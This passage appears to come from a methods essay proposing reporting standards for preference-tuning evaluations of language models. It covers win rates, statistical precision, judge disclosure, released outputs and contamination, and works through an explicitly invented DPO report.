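For win rates, the most useful guidance is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a nonbinding blog post. The institute proposes that evaluators give the judge's version and prompt, say how far people checked its scores, and disclose any relationship with the developer. It also recommends confidence intervals in almost every evaluation, but its advice on reading them is weak, because two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The institute suggests that if two models score 83 and 87 out of 100 and their intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think one is better. That is right for 100 questions,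 but with the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the intervals would still overlap slightly, and even a test that ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions would give a p-value of about 0.01.

Arawjo complains more broadly that guidelines of this kind, including those from NIST and Canada, often don't name statistical methods.

Research projects offer more specific rules, but adopting them is voluntary. In Li's OXRL software, a researcher adds a new training method by writing its loss function, and the data, optimizer and learning rate stay the same for every method. Li's protocol requires testing on GSM8K with exact-match scoring, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons. Li also releases the settings and raw outputs. The protocol doesn't use a judge or win rates, and it doesn't include a search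 for each method's best settings.

Kotawala found no standard for what to report alongside a score gap between two models, and proposed a resolution ratio, q. It is the number of items in the benchmark divided by N*, the number needed to resolve a gap of the observed size. A q below 1 means the benchmark is too small to resolve that gap. For a single comparison, q is only a rescaled p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it is harder to misread. Like a p-value, it does not protect against a biased judge.

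### Evidence on compliance

Only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that Arawjo cites. The share may be different among papers on preference tuning.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, grouped about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5% of these, at least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing. For ordinary benchmarks, they required only the sampling temperature, which was missing in 93.9% of cases, and the maximum response length, which was missing in 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

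These figures may overstate the neglect. The researchers collected results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, so a temperature that a developer gave only in a technical report could count as missing. Their figure for benchmark documentation needs more caution. The median benchmark had about three fields of a 28-field form filled in (10.7%). But a tool supplies much of that form, and it had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is one without a description.

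Few results get an independent check. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size, but readers can't tell which ones without the evaluation settings.

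### A standard for the four claims

The requirements should depend on the claim, because a paper that recommends a training method needs more evidence than one that reports a single improved model. In the table, "fit" means the tuned model fits held-out preferences better, "quality" means its own responses are better, "method" means one training method beats another, and "retention" means nothing else got worse.

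| Item | What researchers state | Required for | Advisable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splits | Pairs and prompts in each set; how many test prompts also occur in the final training mix | All claims | |
| Metric | The exact formula; the credit for a tie; counts of wins, losses and ties | All claims | |
| Precision | Number of separate prompts; a 95% interval for each score; a paired interval for each difference | All claims | |
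| Starting model | Its score on the same items (for fit, its ranking accuracy) | All claims | |
| Other baselines | Supervised training on the chosen responses; standard DPO; the settings and number of runs tried for every method | Method | Quality |
| Seeds | Number of training runs and the score of each | Method | Fit, quality, retention |
| Comparison | Opponent, prompts, decoding settings, chat templates, judge version, judge prompt, order of responses | Quality; method, if it rests on a win rate | |
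| Human check | Human labels on a random sample of prompts; the win rate after correction | Quality, if the claim is about what people prefer | Method |
| Length | Average response length of each model; plain and length-controlled win rates | Quality; method, if it rests on a win rate | |
| Other abilities | Scores before and after tuning, with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance | Retention | Quality, method |
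| Drift | KL divergence from the starting model, in total and per token | Method | Fit, quality, retention |
| Full list of tests | Every benchmark run on the final models, with scores, including those outside the main table | All claims | |
| Outputs | A file with one row per item, holding the responses, log-probabilities and verdicts | Quality, method | Fit, retention |

Researchers may answer any required item with "not done", but they must then drop or narrow any claim that depends on it. This rule lets a group publish an incomplete study honestly and makes the gaps easy to find.

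Some of these markings are debatable. Drift is only background information when a paper describes a single model, but a fair comparison of methods has to report it. Human labels are the most expensive item, so they are required only for claims about what people prefer. A paper without human labels can still claim that a named judge preferred the tuned model.

Releasing outputs is easy, since a set of 500 responses of 330 tokens each takes up less than a megabyte. If researchers had released theirs for every older benchmark, others could rescore them whenever a company retired a judge. The one good reason to withhold some outputs is that they could help people misuse a model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises sharing test details that carry this risk with trusted parties instead of publishing them. For jailbreak tests, researchers can publish the counts and a general description, and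 give the prompts and responses only to vetted evaluators.

### An invented report

Suppose a team tunes an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The team and all the numbers in this example are invented. The first draft has this headline:

> DPO raises preference accuracy from 0% to 66%, wins 60% of comparisons with the starting model, and preserves general ability.

The team then fills in the form. All ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

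| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claims | Fit, quality and retention; no claim about the method |
| Data splits | 20,000 training pairs; 300 validation prompts; 1,000 test pairs, one per prompt. The training data contains 200 of the test prompts, so the main result uses the other 800 |
| Reward accuracy | 500 of 800 pairs, 62.5% (59.1 to 65.9); ties earn nothing, and none occurred |
| Simple rule | Always picking the longer response: 58.0%. The model's lead is 4.5 points (0.5 to 8.5) |
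| Ranking accuracy | 46.0% before and 50.0% after; gain of 4.0 points (1.9 to 6.1); resolution ratio 1.8 |
| Search and seeds | Five values of β and one learning rate, compared on the validation prompts; one seed |
| Other baselines | Not done |
| Comparison | 500 new prompts against the starting model; temperature 0.7 for both; an open-weight judge that sees both orders; version, prompts and templates in the released files |
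| Judge's verdicts | 210 wins, 140 losses, 150 ties; 57.0% with half credit for ties (53.4 to 60.6) |
| Human check | On 200 random prompts, people gave the tuned model 54.0% and the judge gave it 57.5%. They agreed on 139 prompts and chose opposite winners on 13. Corrected win rate: 53.5% (48.3 to 58.7) |
| Length | 240 tokens before, 330 after; length-controlled win rate 53% |
| MMLU, margin 1 point | 66.0% before, 65.8% after; change −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3); passed |
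| GSM8K, margin 3 points | 76.0% before, 75.1% after; change −0.9 (−2.6 to +0.8); passed |
| Jailbreaks resisted, 300 prompts, margin 3 points | 85.0% before, 73.0% after; change −12.0 (−16.9 to −7.1); failed |
| Drift | KL divergence of 14 per response, 0.04 per token |
| Other tests run | MT-Bench: 7.4 before, 7.4 after |
| Outputs | Responses, log-probabilities, verdicts and human labels released; jailbreak material available to vetted evaluators |

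The new headline is longer and much less impressive:

> In one run, DPO shifted an 8-billion-parameter model towards the preferred response on 62.5% of 800 unseen pairs. An automatic judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the starting model's, but the win rate was 53.5% after correction with human labels, which is compatible with no improvement. Knowledge and maths scores stayed within the margins set in advance. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 12 points.

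The team calculated every number in the first headline correctly. The starting accuracy of 0% came from scoring an untuned model's ties as errors. The 66% figure included the 200 prompts from the training data, on which the model ranked 160 pairs correctly. The 60% figure left out 150 ties. The claim "preserves general ability" was based on the average of MMLU and GSM8K, which fell by 0.6 points. The jailbreak test was in an appendix.

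Most of the corrections use data the team already had. The human labels are new work, and 200 of them take ten hours at three minutes each. That many labels are too few to settle whether people prefer the tuned model. If its true win rate is 53.5% and ties stay this common, showing an improvement with human labels alone would take about 1,100 comparisons. The team could instead report that the judge preferred the tuned model in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and make no claim about people.

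### Cost to small groups

A standard that required the hyperparameter searches a large company can run would shut out university groups with only a few GPUs. Requiring less evidence for weaker claims avoids most of this problem. Suppose a training run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 GPU-hours at $3 each. A claim about a new method requires runs of that method, standard DPO and supervised training. Each is run at five settings with one seed, then at its best setting with two more seeds. The 21 runs cost $504 in total.

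| Strength of claim | Training runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model improved on its starting model | 1 | 8 | $24 |
| This method beat the others on this model and dataset | 21 | 168 | $504 |
| This method is better in general (three combinations of model and dataset) | 63 | 504 | $1,512 |

Generating and judging the responses costs extra, and the figures rise steeply for larger models. Three combinations are also a minimal requirement for a general claim. But a group that can afford only one run on a large model can still publish the claim in the top row. Broad comparisons are cheap on smaller models. Li's study of about 240 runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, took roughly 235 GPU-hours, or about $700 at the same price.

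Filling in a reporting form also takes time. Reuel and colleagues argue that doing it by hand duplicates work researchers have already done for other documents, and that checklists have had poor uptake partly for this reason. Their system reads results from the files that common evaluation programs produce. The same approach would work for most of the proposed form, because training and evaluation software already has the settings, counts and response lengths. Researchers would still have to write the claim, the acceptable losses and the reasons for anything missing.

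### Boxes ticked without substance

A checklist should ask for numbers rather than accept "yes", because an answer such as "150 ties, half credit" is harder to write without having checked. Numbers can still be careless or wrong, and a complete form is little evidence of the quality of the work. Reuel and colleagues make the same point about their own completeness score, and their system shows readers which fields are empty without giving grades or pass marks.

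To encourage compliance, a conference could spot-check one accepted paper in twenty by recomputing its main result from the released file, which takes minutes when each row holds a verdict. This would catch a wrong tie rule, a miscounted test set or an interval that ignores repeated prompts, but not researchers who ran ten evaluations and released only one. The standard relies on researchers to list every test honestly, though a dated plan filed before the final evaluation would make omissions easier to spot.

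### Training to the test

If every paper has to report the same benchmarks, developers will tune their models to do well on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The risk is real, although Fenkell has an interest in raising it because his company builds unpublished tests.

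A fixed suite can mislead even when nobody games it. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li's five main methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems. SimPO moved from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, and the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was zero. The MATH gaps are so small that the new order may be mostly noise, but a suite containing only GSM8K would have made the choice of method look far more important than it was on harder maths.

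The usual defence against contamination is to keep test questions secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers never see. The service starts with models that process images as well as text, on subjects such as genomics, so it offers little to researchers comparing DPO variants. The Canadian institute suggests publishing part of each benchmark and withholding the rest. It adds that this reduces contamination much only if the withheld share is large, and that evaluators still disagree about how much is enough.

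A dated suite could combine these ideas. A neutral body would publish an edition each year, with a fixed list of tests, a named judge and an expiry date, and papers would cite the edition beside their scores. The body would randomly split each test's prompts into a public half and a secret half. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 500 prompts in each half and scores near 60%, the difference has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so the check would reveal heavy contamination but miss mild cases.

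To keep half the prompts secret, the organisers would have to generate the responses themselves, using model weights or access that developers submit, because developers who generated their own responses would see the prompts. The organisers would also need to limit submissions, perhaps to one per method in each edition, because repeated scores would let developers choose settings that do well on the secret prompts.

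Changing the suite every year makes results from different years hard to compare. To link them, the organisers could run the same few open-weight models on both the old and new editions. Researchers should also add at least one test for the ability their training data seems most likely to damage, because a common suite won't cover every ability that training can damage.
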